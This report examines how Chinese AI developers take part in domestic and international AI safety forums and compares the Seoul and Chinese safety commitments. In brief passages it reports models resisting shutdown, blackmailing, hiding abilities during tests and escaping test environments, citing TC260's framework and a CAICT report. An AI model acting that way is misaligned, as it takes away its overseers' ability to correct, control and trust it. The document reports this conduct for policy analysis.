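# Chinese AI companies in domestic and international AI safety dialogues

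## Who are the companies, what are the forums, and what counts as taking part?

Chinese AI companies encounter AI safety questions in two kinds of setting. At home, they deal with regulators, state-backed industry bodies and a very large annual conference in Shanghai. Abroad, and in small meetings with foreign scientists, they deal with people who worry mostly about severe risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since 2023, some of these companies have signed voluntary safety promises, and a few of their founders have personally signed public warnings. It is hard to establish whether company representatives express safety views to these foreign audiences that they do not express to domestic ones. The answer depends heavily on who counts as a company, which forum is considered, and what each kind of participation commits them to.

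### The developers, and some bodies that resemble them

Nine companies matter most, and five of them are young firms whose main business is building models. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a quantitative hedge fund and became famous abroad in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. Zhipu, a Beijing company with roots in Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models and uses the name Z.ai internationally. Carnegie Endowment (2025) ranked it third by market share among Chinese firms that supply language models to businesses. Moonshot AI, also in Beijing, makes Kimi. MiniMax, in Shanghai, builds language and video models, and its investors include Alibaba and Tencent. StepFun, also in Shanghai, works mainly on models that handle images and sound as well as text.

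The other four are large internet companies that build AI models alongside many other businesses: Alibaba (online retail and cloud computing, with the Qwen models), Tencent (the messaging service WeChat, with Hunyuan), ByteDance (TikTok, with the chatbot Doubao) and Baidu (web search, with Ernie). The two groups have investment ties, but a promise by MiniMax does not bind Alibaba or Tencent. All nine have released at least some open-weight models, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, and the release cannot be undone. A tenth firm, 01.AI, also appears in lists of signatories.

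Several research bodies are easy to mistake for companies, which matters because much of the public talk about extreme risk comes from people who work at them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed institute that trains and tests models. The Beijing Academy of AI does research and convenes other researchers. Tsinghua University has a governance institute under the policy scholar Xue Lan and a computer science institute under Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner. In July 2025, for example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a detailed framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models, co-written with Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore. Developers may use the framework as a guideline, but its publication did not commit any of them to anything. Concordia AI's newsletters are among the best records of the events in this report. The group also hosts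 forums and its chief executive signs statements, so it knows these events well but is also a participant in them.

Safety vendors also need to be distinguished from developers. RealAI, a Beijing company, sells testing and protection for AI systems, and a vendor that warns of AI risk is partly describing the demand for its own products. Signatory counts combine developers with other kinds of companies. Five firms joined China's domestic safety commitments in July 2025, raising the total from 17 to 22, but none was among the nine developers. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that summer's conference, they were two phone makers (Honor and Vivo), two cybersecurity companies (Sangfor and Qi An Xin) and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE.

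### The forums

The World AI Conference (WAIC) is held in Shanghai every year, backed by the city and several central ministries. It combines a trade fair, a diplomatic event and an academic meeting. State leaders address an opening forum, crowds visit an exhibition hall, and outside organisers run more than 100 smaller forums. Concordia AI counted 16 of these on safety and governance in 2025, up from 15 the year before. The Chinese hosts also issue declarations and action plans at the conference. Much of the programme is public, and some of it is recorded in full, but some meetings held alongside it are closed. Industry representatives attended a July 2025 workshop on early warning for AI crises, but it ran under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to attribute remarks, so nothing they said there can be used as evidence.

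The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are much smaller. The Safe AI Forum organises them, as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains, and invites senior scientists from China and the West along with some policy and industry figures. The talks are private but produce a short public statement signed by individuals.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and others. It is a coalition of existing institutions (its Chinese name translates literally as "network"), including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy, Tsinghua and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In October 2025, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary in AI Frontiers, described CnAISDA as having no dedicated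 staff or budget and as built mainly to engage with foreigners. Its most visible product so far is a revised version of the AI Safety Commitments, which came out of a public session at WAIC in 2025. CAICT and an affiliated industry alliance run these voluntary commitments for Chinese companies.

The last type of forum is the international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The host government invites other governments, companies and researchers, and publishes whatever they agree. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* gives 100 participants at Bletchley, over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi, so readers can infer much less about a company from its attendance in 2026 than in 2023. The key text for companies is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, a set of voluntary promises about severe risks.

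### Five degrees of taking part

"Company X took part in a safety dialogue" can mean at least five things.

1. Attending. Moonshot AI had a booth at WAIC in July 2026, as its new model Kimi K3 was causing a stir in Washington. Samm Sacks of New America, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, found the booth rather bare. Visitors who followed the company on social media could win free tokens, the units in which AI firms sell usage. A booth like that conveys no view about safety at all.

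2. Speaking. In July 2024 Zhang Ya-Qin joined a forum on frontier safety that Concordia AI hosted at WAIC. The organisers billed him as a former president of Baidu, and "former" is the operative word: he could speak for himself, and Baidu was not on the stage. Serving executives are harder to find. Concordia AI's long account of the 2025 conference names none from the nine developers as a speaker on safety, although a recap of that sort is a selection and can miss people.

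3. Personal signature. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed the statement that came out of the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai in July 2025. The signature records what he thinks. StepFun undertook nothing.

4. Corporate signature. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that the UK government announced as signatories of the Seoul commitments in May 2024. It thereby agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, a plan in which a developer names severe risks, sets thresholds and explains what it will do on reaching them.

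5. Publishing what was promised. The clean example is Korean. Naver signed at Seoul and then published such a framework, which appears in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by an American evaluation organisation. In a version of that list from early 2025, METR had Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among the signatories that had not yet published one. Half a year later AI Frontiers still judged that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments.

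Scoring companies by how many statements they have signed would be misleading. Zhipu made a promise at Seoul, and its founder, Tang Jie, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter asking governments to agree on things no AI system should be allowed to do. Counting both would double Zhipu's score, even though Tang is listed under *Individual Signatories* and the company's promise had produced no framework as of late 2025. A company that published a serious safety plan without signing anything would score lower than Zhipu.

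These forms of participation also carry different risks. A booth is advertising. An executive who signs a statement risks some personal standing. A corporate signature gives outsiders something to hold the company to, and publication gives them something to read and criticise. There is no sensible way to measure all of these on a single scale.

A company's absence is even harder to interpret, because a list of signatories doesn't show whether the company refused, was never invited, or wanted to sign but thought it unwise. The creators of the Seoul commitments approached other Chinese companies before the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which cautioned that their absence did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

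### One word for safety and security

Even a clear corporate signature leaves some doubt about what the company agreed to, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security".

In his speech at WAIC in July 2026, for example, Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems that would "strengthen the line of security" and keep AI under human control, according to the English version quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. Nearly the same sentence appears in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a national guidance document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. The framework uses the phrase 筑牢安全底线, roughly "build a solid *anquan* bottom line", and the committee's own English title for the document translates *anquan* as "safety". "Security" makes an English reader think of hackers, hostile states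 and public order, while "safety" would make the sentence seem to be about machines that might slip out of control. The Chinese allows both readings, and Xi probably meant both. Translations of the framework's title also differ, with CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* using "security".

*Anquan* covers a wide range of risks. The risk catalogue in TC260's 2026 framework includes models that deceive their evaluators, attacks that trick a model into producing unlawful content, and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to the state's approach, and that parts of this approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". That may not describe how any particular engineer thinks. But because the term is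 so broad, an executive who promises *anquan* in Shanghai may have censorship rules and data protection in mind, while a foreign reader of the English version pictures loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions and that nobody can stop or correct. A comparison of what companies tell different audiences therefore has to rest on the specific risks they name, such as refusal to shut down or help with biological weapons, and where possible on the Chinese text.

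### The rules that apply anyway

Chinese companies are subject to binding rules whatever they sign. National measures on generative AI services have applied since August 2023 to companies that offer such services to the public in China. The wider body of regulation requires testing before deployment and labels on AI-generated content, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. Newer rules forbid companion services to offer minors a virtual partner or family member, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Requirements on the underlying models are lighter; Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group calls them "modest" in the DigiChina forum. The AI Safety Governance Framework adds guidance to these rules. In version 3.0, the drafters describe models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of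 a test environment and attacked real systems, and they ask whether AI that improves itself could develop beyond human prediction and control. The official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), counts companies among the drafters without naming any. Since September 2026 at the latest, executives in Beijing who voice concern about losing control of AI have been able to cite a government-backed document, so it is hard to attribute a company's silence at home to the subject being forbidden.

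### Timeline, October 2023 to October 2026

- 18–20 October 2023: The first IDAIS meeting took place at Ditchley Park in England, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025); Noema places it at Bletchley Park, apparently by confusion with the summit two weeks later. On 20 October China's foreign ministry issued its Global AI Governance Initiative.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. China and the United States both signed its declaration.
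- 10–11 March 2024: IDAIS met in Beijing and issued a statement on red lines, capabilities or behaviours that no AI system should have.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies, Zhipu among them, signed the Seoul commitments.
- 4–7 July 2024: Premier Li Qiang opened WAIC, where the hosts announced a Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance.
- 9 September 2024: TC260 released version 1.0 of its framework, which SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) reproduces in English. IDAIS met in Venice the same month.
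- December 2024: Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the domestic AI Safety Commitments.
- 7 February 2025: The British government added MiniMax and 01.AI to the Seoul list, as MLex (2025) reported. CnAISDA made its debut that month alongside the Paris summit.
- 22–28 July 2025: IDAIS met in Shanghai just before WAIC, and CnAISDA released the revised domestic commitments at the conference.
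- 15 September 2025: TC260 released version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in it about loss of control and the abuse of open models.
- February 2026: India hosted the New Delhi summit. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* drew attention to the stock market filings of Zhipu and MiniMax as a new source on how the two companies talk about safety.
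- 31 March 2026: A new TC260 working group on AI safety held its first meeting. Its chair heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its vice-chairs come from state bodies, with no company in the leadership, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.
- May 2026: China and the United States launched an AI dialogue. Three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reported.
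- 17–20 July 2026: Xi attended WAIC in person for the first time and warned of loss of control. China established the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.
- September 2026: TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September, shortly before Xi met Donald Trump. The month's headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* also include a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3.
- October 2026: On 15 October Concordia AI reported a new safety department at ByteDance. On 29 October it covered new Chinese export controls on AI, and curbs on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyber attacks.

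## What have Chinese developers done at AI summits outside China?

Chinese companies have done little at the four international AI summits. Official lists show two at the first summit and one at the second, and three have signed the Seoul commitments. The Chinese government has been more active, signing the main declarations in Britain, France and India. Those signatures do not bind companies, so the table lists government and company actions separately.

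| Summit | Chinese companies named as taking part | Chinese company signatures on a safety text | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Alibaba, Tencent | None known | Signed the Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Tencent | Zhipu | Attended, but did not sign the ministerial statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | Baidu and Lenovo, in an environmental coalition | MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined the Seoul commitments | Signed the final statement |
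| New Delhi, February 2026 | None known | None known | Signed the New Delhi Declaration |

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British hosts invited companies as well as governments and published the list of confirmed attendees just before the summit opened. The list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes forty companies, investors and industry bodies, of which two, Alibaba and Tencent, are Chinese. It does not include Baidu, ByteDance or any of the five young model developers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI appear under academia and civil society. The list shows only whom the hosts expected, but Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #4* reports that Alibaba and Tencent did attend, and Concordia AI's chief executive was at the summit.

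The published proceedings don't show what either company said. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises eight roundtables from the first day, chaired by ministers, officials, academics and heads of non-profit organisations. The summaries don't attribute remarks to participants or record which companies joined which roundtable. Some of the discussion bore directly on Alibaba's business. A group chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences noted that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities after its release, and wanted an open discussion of the benefits and risks. Another, chaired by Singapore's communications minister Josephine Teo, considered whether the risk of losing control might justify pausing some parts of frontier development. A comment from Alibaba in either discussion would help in comparing what Chinese companies say to foreign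 and domestic audiences.

At Bletchley, eight companies agreed to give deeper access to their models before release. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* describes that group as Western-centric. The record shows only that Alibaba and Tencent attended.

The Chinese government's participation is better documented. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening plenary and called for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have more of a voice. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. On the second day, Britain held a smaller ministerial meeting for "like-minded" participants and did not list China among them, but The Japan Times (2023) reported that Wu's ministry later said he had attended. An official list can therefore omit an attendee, so a company missing from one may still have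 been present.

### Seoul, May 2024

Six months later, Tencent was the only Chinese company on the official list of participants for the Seoul summit (UK government, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Alibaba was no longer listed. Zhipu's absence from the list is more surprising, because it was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments.

Fourteen of the 16 signatories also appear on the summit's participant list. The exceptions are Zhipu and the American start-up Inflection AI, so a company evidently did not need to attend in order to sign. Three companies attended without signing: Tencent and two Korean firms, LG AI Research and SK Telecom. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) does not name the Chinese companies that the creators of the commitments had approached, so Tencent may have refused to sign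 or may never have received an offer.

The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, alongside other signatories and outside experts. Zhang described safety as a "crucial responsibility" that comes with artificial general intelligence, and said developers must prioritise measures to align AI systems with human values and ethical standards. Serving heads of Chinese developers have made few such statements to foreign audiences about the most advanced AI. But Zhang's statement was very general: he named no particular danger, such as biological weapons or an AI system that evades its operators, and did not mention the promise to hold back a model, the most striking commitment Zhipu had just made.

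Two Chinese academics, neither speaking for a developer, were more specific in the same announcement. Yi Zeng wanted thresholds for "meaningful, effective and sufficient human control", and wanted them to be compatible between companies and countries. Zhang Ya-Qin, by then a dean at Tsinghua, welcomed the prospect of companies managing the most severe risks and being more open about how they did it.

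The Chinese government did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risk, although Zhipu had promised the day before to set thresholds. The hosts had invited China only to the ministerial meeting on the summit's second day, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that China attended in person, with people from government, academia, civil society and "top companies". The statement that came out of the meeting gave two examples of severe risk: AI that meaningfully helps people trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight through deception or by copying itself.

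### What a signatory of the Seoul commitments promises

The commitments are short, with eight numbered paragraphs. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, has an archived copy from before any more companies joined, titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

A signatory first assesses the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. The assessment covers what the models can do, where people will use them, how people might misuse them, and how well the safeguards work. The company should also consider test results from outsiders, including independent evaluators and its home government.

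The company then sets thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduces it. The text doesn't list severe risks, so each company has to choose its own. It must explain how it arrived at the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models are to the thresholds. For example, a developer might decide that no model should be able to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. It would then have to test for that ability and publish its reasoning for the limit.

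The company then explains what safeguards it will use to keep risks below its thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting unreleased model weights from theft. It also sets out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

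In the last part, on accountability, signatories agreed to assign people and resources to the work, report publicly on how they are carrying out their promises, and explain what role, if any, outsiders have in checking them. They were to publish most of this in a safety framework by the summit in France. They also affirmed general good practices, such as hiring people to attack their own models to find weaknesses and rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

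All of this is voluntary, and the text provides for no inspector and no penalty. A company may also change its approach later if it explains why in public. Some of the wording has particular consequences for Chinese developers:

- The commitments cover only frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A developer whose best model trails the American leaders could argue that it has nothing to assess yet. That argument was easier to make in 2024 than it is now.
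- Companies may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or expose sensitive commercial information. They should still share those details with trusted parties such as the home government, which for Zhipu means Beijing. A Chinese signatory could keep a good part of its promise in reports to Chinese officials that no foreign reader ever sees. The framework itself, though, has to be public.
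- The promise to hold back a dangerous model has to take effect before an open-weight release, so for developers of open models the decision to publish is the whole test.

The promise to stop also distinguishes this text from the one Chinese companies signed at home in December 2024. Singer found much similar language on testing and transparency in the two, but he judged that the Seoul text was fundamentally about red lines and what a company does on reaching them, while the domestic one was not. Zhipu therefore formally agreed to something abroad that it did not agree to in the same form at home. This does not show that its executives hold a view they keep from domestic audiences, since the company accepted a text that the British and South Korean governments were presenting to everyone. Zhang's own words were much milder than the document he endorsed.

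### Paris, February 2025

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the commitments at the Seoul summit, but two others joined less than nine months later. The British government added more organisations to the official page on 7 February 2025. The update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the change without naming them, but MLex identified four the same day: MiniMax and 01.AI from China, and Nvidia and Magic from the United States. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) also counts 16 original signatories and four later ones, so three of the 20 are Chinese. The log showed no further additions in June 2026.

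The additions attracted very little notice. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy whose author attended side events in Paris, reports that the website was changed two days before the summit, with no public announcement. According to the log, the change came three days before the summit, which opened on 10 February. Zhipu's signature had come with a press release and a statement from its chief executive, while MiniMax and 01.AI each got one line on a web page. The British technology ministry did not reply when MLex asked about the additions.

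01.AI, which specialises in open language models, is the company of Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who previously held senior posts at Google and Microsoft. Like MiniMax, it was a young company with some interest in foreign customers and investors. The larger firms did not join them. Of the nine main developers, only Zhipu and MiniMax are on the Seoul list, which leaves out Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun. Two weeks before the Paris summit, when DeepSeek's R1 was making headlines worldwide, Singer had hoped that more Chinese signatures there might help build an international consensus within the industry. The addition of two start-ups to an unannounced list met that hope only modestly.

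The commitments gave signatories until the Paris summit to publish a safety framework, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before that deadline. They may have informally agreed on a later date with the British government, but the text doesn't provide for one. In December 2025, METR still listed all three Chinese companies among the signatories that hadn't published a framework.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) shows that MiniMax and 01.AI had also signed the domestic commitments on 24 December 2024, about six weeks before their names appeared on the Seoul list. Singer describes a similar order in the government's behaviour. China issued its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which allowed it to present the ideas as having Chinese roots. Committing at home may have made it easier for the two companies to commit abroad,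 but Zhipu made its commitments in the opposite order, and two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

In Paris, Baidu and the computer maker Lenovo became founding members of a French-led coalition for sustainable AI, alongside 35 other technology companies from the United States and Europe, according to Geopolitechs. The coalition aims to reduce AI's environmental damage. Members make no promise about weapons, loss of control or the release of dangerous models, so Baidu's membership should not be counted as a safety commitment like the one MiniMax made around the same summit.

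The Chinese government sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to Paris as Xi Jinping's special representative. He was much more senior than the vice minister who had gone to Bletchley. China signed the final statement with more than 60 others, while the United States and Britain did not. Concordia AI describes the statement as mostly about promoting AI development, with safety and trust as conditions for enjoying the benefits, and considers that the summit failed to produce concrete safety measures like those of earlier summits. The statement contained little on severe risk, but in the same week the names of MiniMax and 01.AI appeared under a text almost entirely about it. China's signature in Paris was therefore a poor guide to what its companies had promised, since these two had promised more than the signature suggested and most of the others had promised less.

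Geopolitechs also reports some of what Chinese participants said among themselves at the Paris summit. Many thought the summit had moved away from safety and towards development and innovation. Some expected the safety debate to cool, and believed the public and policymakers would not act until scientists had stronger evidence that existential risks were imminent. These views sound candid, and they are less worried than anything in the Seoul text. But the newsletter does not identify the speakers, who could as easily have been academics or officials as company staff. Many academics were in Paris for the debut of CnAISDA at a side event.

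### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth summit was held in India from 16 to 21 February 2026, and TIME found China "all but absent". IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the executives who attended, but mentions nobody from a Chinese company. The American companies sent their leaders even though, according to Fortune (2026), many people had hoped the summit would help middle powers shape the AI era, so that the gains would not go mainly to a few American and Chinese companies.

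The Indian hosts offered companies the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which consist of two voluntary promises. The first is to work together on evidence for policymakers about how people use AI in practice, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Unlike the Seoul commitments, this promise doesn't require a company to name severe risks or say when it would withhold a model.

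The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names no Chinese signatories in New Delhi. Its list may be incomplete, because the names follow the word "including". A Chinese company could also have signed without appearing among the participants, as Zhipu did at Seoul, but no one has reported a Chinese signature in New Delhi.

China was among the 89 signatories of the New Delhi Declaration, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), but the government's signature is again separate from what Chinese companies did. The paper also noted that the Chinese presence was limited. DGA Group saw the contrast with the larger American and allied delegations as a sign of geopolitical competition. The summit also fell in the week of Chinese New Year, and relations between China and India are poor. TIME calls the two countries strategic adversaries. Executives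 had several possible reasons to stay home, so a company's absence is very weak evidence of what it thinks about safety.

### The UN and US–China dialogues

Two diplomatic channels have opened since the New Delhi summit: the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to meet in Geneva in July 2026, and the AI talks between the United States and China. It is unclear whether any Chinese developer has taken part in either.

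A report that "China" took part would not show whether any Chinese developer did. At Seoul, the British government's closing announcement mentioned only "top companies" in the Chinese contingent, and only a separate participant list showed that Tencent was one of them. For Geneva or the bilateral talks, similar evidence would be a delegation list that names a company, or a speech by one of its executives. A developer could also advise Chinese negotiators in private. That might matter a good deal for policy, but it would leave no public statement to compare with what the company says at home.

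## What did Chinese companies promise in the AI Safety Commitments at home?

Seventeen Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI, seven months after Zhipu became the only Chinese company to sign safety commitments at the Seoul summit. The think tank CAICT drafted the text and released it through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), according to CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025). Concordia AI considers the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken by then.

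### The 17 signatories

China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists signatories by their legal names, some of which are hard to recognise. Shanghai Xiyu is MiniMax, Beijing Zero One Everything is 01.AI, and "Beijing DeepQuest" is an odd English rendering of DeepSeek's Chinese name. The list also includes Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu, which are easier to recognise. ByteDance itself isn't on the list, but its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine, is.

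The other nine are Huawei, the payments company Ant Group, the speech recognition firm iFlytek, the computer vision firms SenseTime and Megvii, the business software company Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile, and the AI arm of China Telecom.

If Volcano Engine's signature counts as ByteDance's, seven of the nine main developers signed the domestic commitments, all but Moonshot and StepFun. Only two signed the Seoul commitments. StepFun's absence from the domestic list is odd because its co-founder later signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. No public source explains that absence.

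### The six promises of December 2024

1. Safety teams. A signatory appoints someone to be responsible for AI safety, sets up a specialised team, and manages risk from development through to deployment. It defines "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes appropriate measures when it releases a model openly.

2. Testing. Before releasing or updating a model, the company has a red team attack it to find weaknesses. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.

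3. Data security. The company watches for data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt material in the training data. It also encrypts operational data and prevents its models from leaking business secrets, private information or files that users have uploaded.

4. Infrastructure security. The company monitors the software and hardware its AI runs on, regularly tries to break into its own systems, and prepares an emergency procedure that makes clear who is accountable.

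5. Transparency. The company discloses how it governs safety, what its models can do, where they are suitable and where they fall short. It informs the public of potential risks in model documentation, service agreements or similar texts.

6. Frontier research. The company studies risks in new applications such as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and embodied AI, which mostly means robots. The text mentions bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" as examples. The company shares its findings with the public.

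Most of the third and fourth promises describe ordinary corporate cybersecurity, which fits the Chinese title because *anquan* means both safety and security. The commitments mention loss of control only in the phrase "uncontrollable elements", as a subject for research. The preamble presents the commitments as a way to seize development opportunities, with high-level safety supporting "high-quality development", a stock phrase of Chinese economic policy.

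### Clause by clause against the Seoul text

Some of the wording is identical to that of the Seoul commitments, which Singer thought had directly inspired the Chinese text. But the two texts overlap mostly on testing, transparency and research.

| Subject | Domestic text, December 2024 | Seoul text, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI models and systems generally, with particular attention to large models | Frontier models and systems only |
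| Responsibility | A designated safety leader and specialised teams | Assigned roles, responsibilities and resources |
| Testing | Red-teaming before each release or update | Risk assessment before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training; red-teaming; attention to outsiders' results |
| Limits on risk | "Realistic" baselines, which the company sets | Thresholds for severe risk, which the company sets, explains and illustrates |
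| If safeguards fail | No provision | No development or deployment |
| Data | Protection against poisoning, leaks and unauthorised access | No comparable duty |
| Infrastructure | Monitoring, penetration tests, emergency response | Protection of unreleased model weights |
| Open models | "Appropriate" safety measures | No separate duty, but the promise to stop applies |
| Transparency | Public information on capabilities, limits, risks and governance | Similar information, plus a published safety framework by a set date |
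| Research | Risks of new applications, with published findings | Risks of frontier models |

The wider scope of the domestic text helps explain its longer list of signatories. A telecoms operator or a face recognition company can secure its data and servers without building AI models near the frontier. A company that signs the Seoul text commits to fewer kinds of work, but it agrees in advance that some results would stop it from releasing a model.

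The closest thing to a threshold in the domestic text is the "safety risk baseline". The 2025 Chinese version reads 符合实际需求的安全风险基线, roughly "baselines that fit actual needs". Under this wording, a company could set a baseline for dangerous capabilities and refuse to release any model that crossed it, or it could set one for unlawful content or leaks of personal data. CAICT leans towards the second reading in its own advice on red lines and bottom lines. Its example is Alibaba, which defines compliance points for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risks, the report uses an American example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and ties safeguards to them.

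Singer suggests, plausibly, that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to show it was embracing AI after its crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage. Ignorance can't explain their absence, at least by late 2025, because CAICT's report describes tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. But the same report's summary of the Seoul commitments for Chinese readers mentions responsible development and testing before release, and leaves out the thresholds and the promise to stop.

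### An example: a model that can help make a virus

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a new model. During testing, its staff find that the model can guide a person with no laboratory training through making a dangerous virus.

Under the December 2024 text, the staff might never have run that test. The company has to red-team its model, but biology is not among the priorities, and how well a model performs in healthcare is a separate question from whether it would help with a weapon. If the staff did find the problem, the company would need a process for reducing the risk, would have to take "appropriate" measures for the open release, and would have to give the public some notice. It could train the model to refuse such requests, add a warning to the documentation and publish the weights. Anyone who downloaded them could then try to train the refusals away. The company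 could still claim, with some justification, to have kept all six promises.

The Seoul text requires a decision much earlier. The developer should already have said how much help with biological weapons it would consider intolerable, or which other severe risks its thresholds cover. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* refers to "pre-defined thresholds", so a company can't wait for test results and then choose a limit that its model meets. If the model reaches the threshold, the company looks for safeguards that would bring the remaining risk back below it. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests probably wouldn't be enough if people could download the weights, so the company might keep them private and offer the model through its own servers, with filters and monitoring. If those safeguards also failed to reduce the risk enough, the company would have promised to stop developing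 or deploying the model.

The Seoul text also has a weakness here, because each company chooses its own threshold and could set it absurdly high. But the company would have to publish its threshold, and outsiders could object. The Seoul text, the stricter of the two, applies to Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, which signed both, but not to DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Baidu.

### The revision of July 2025

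CAICT presented a revised text at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, together with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID, another government-affiliated think tank. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) contains seven commitments in Chinese and English. The first five are essentially the same as in the earlier version.

The sixth commitment now has signatories assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and prevent abuse "in high-risk scenarios". In the virus example, a company that published the weights with only a warning would struggle to argue that it had prevented abuse in a high-risk scenario, but it would still have no stated capability level at which to hold the model back. Concordia AI points out that the revision doesn't define the frontier risks it refers to. On the day of the release, CAICT's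 head, Yu Xiaohui, publicly warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none of those terms appear in the text.

Concordia AI also noticed that the references to agents and embodied AI had gone. The same deletion removed the phrase "uncontrollable elements" and the mentions of bias and discrimination. The revised commitments cover the misuse of AI by people more fully than the original did, but they no longer refer directly to systems that escape control. That omission may just be the result of tidier drafting, but the word "frontier" in this text is not a sign of growing concern about loss of control.

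In the new seventh commitment, on international cooperation, signatories promise to take part actively in global dialogues on AI safety and governance, and to share experience in identifying, assessing and preventing risks. The same clause covers public education, skills training and narrowing the gap between those who benefit from AI and those who don't. It gives executives a state-backed reason to speak at foreign safety meetings, but doesn't require them to raise any particular risk there. A company could probably satisfy much of the clause with training courses.

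In the English version of the commitments, the drafters describe self-discipline as critical for gaining "the trust of the international community". The Chinese version instead uses 社会信任, the trust of society. Whoever prepared the English version evidently had foreign readers in mind, but its promises closely match the Chinese ones and are no stronger.

### Who has signed the revised text?

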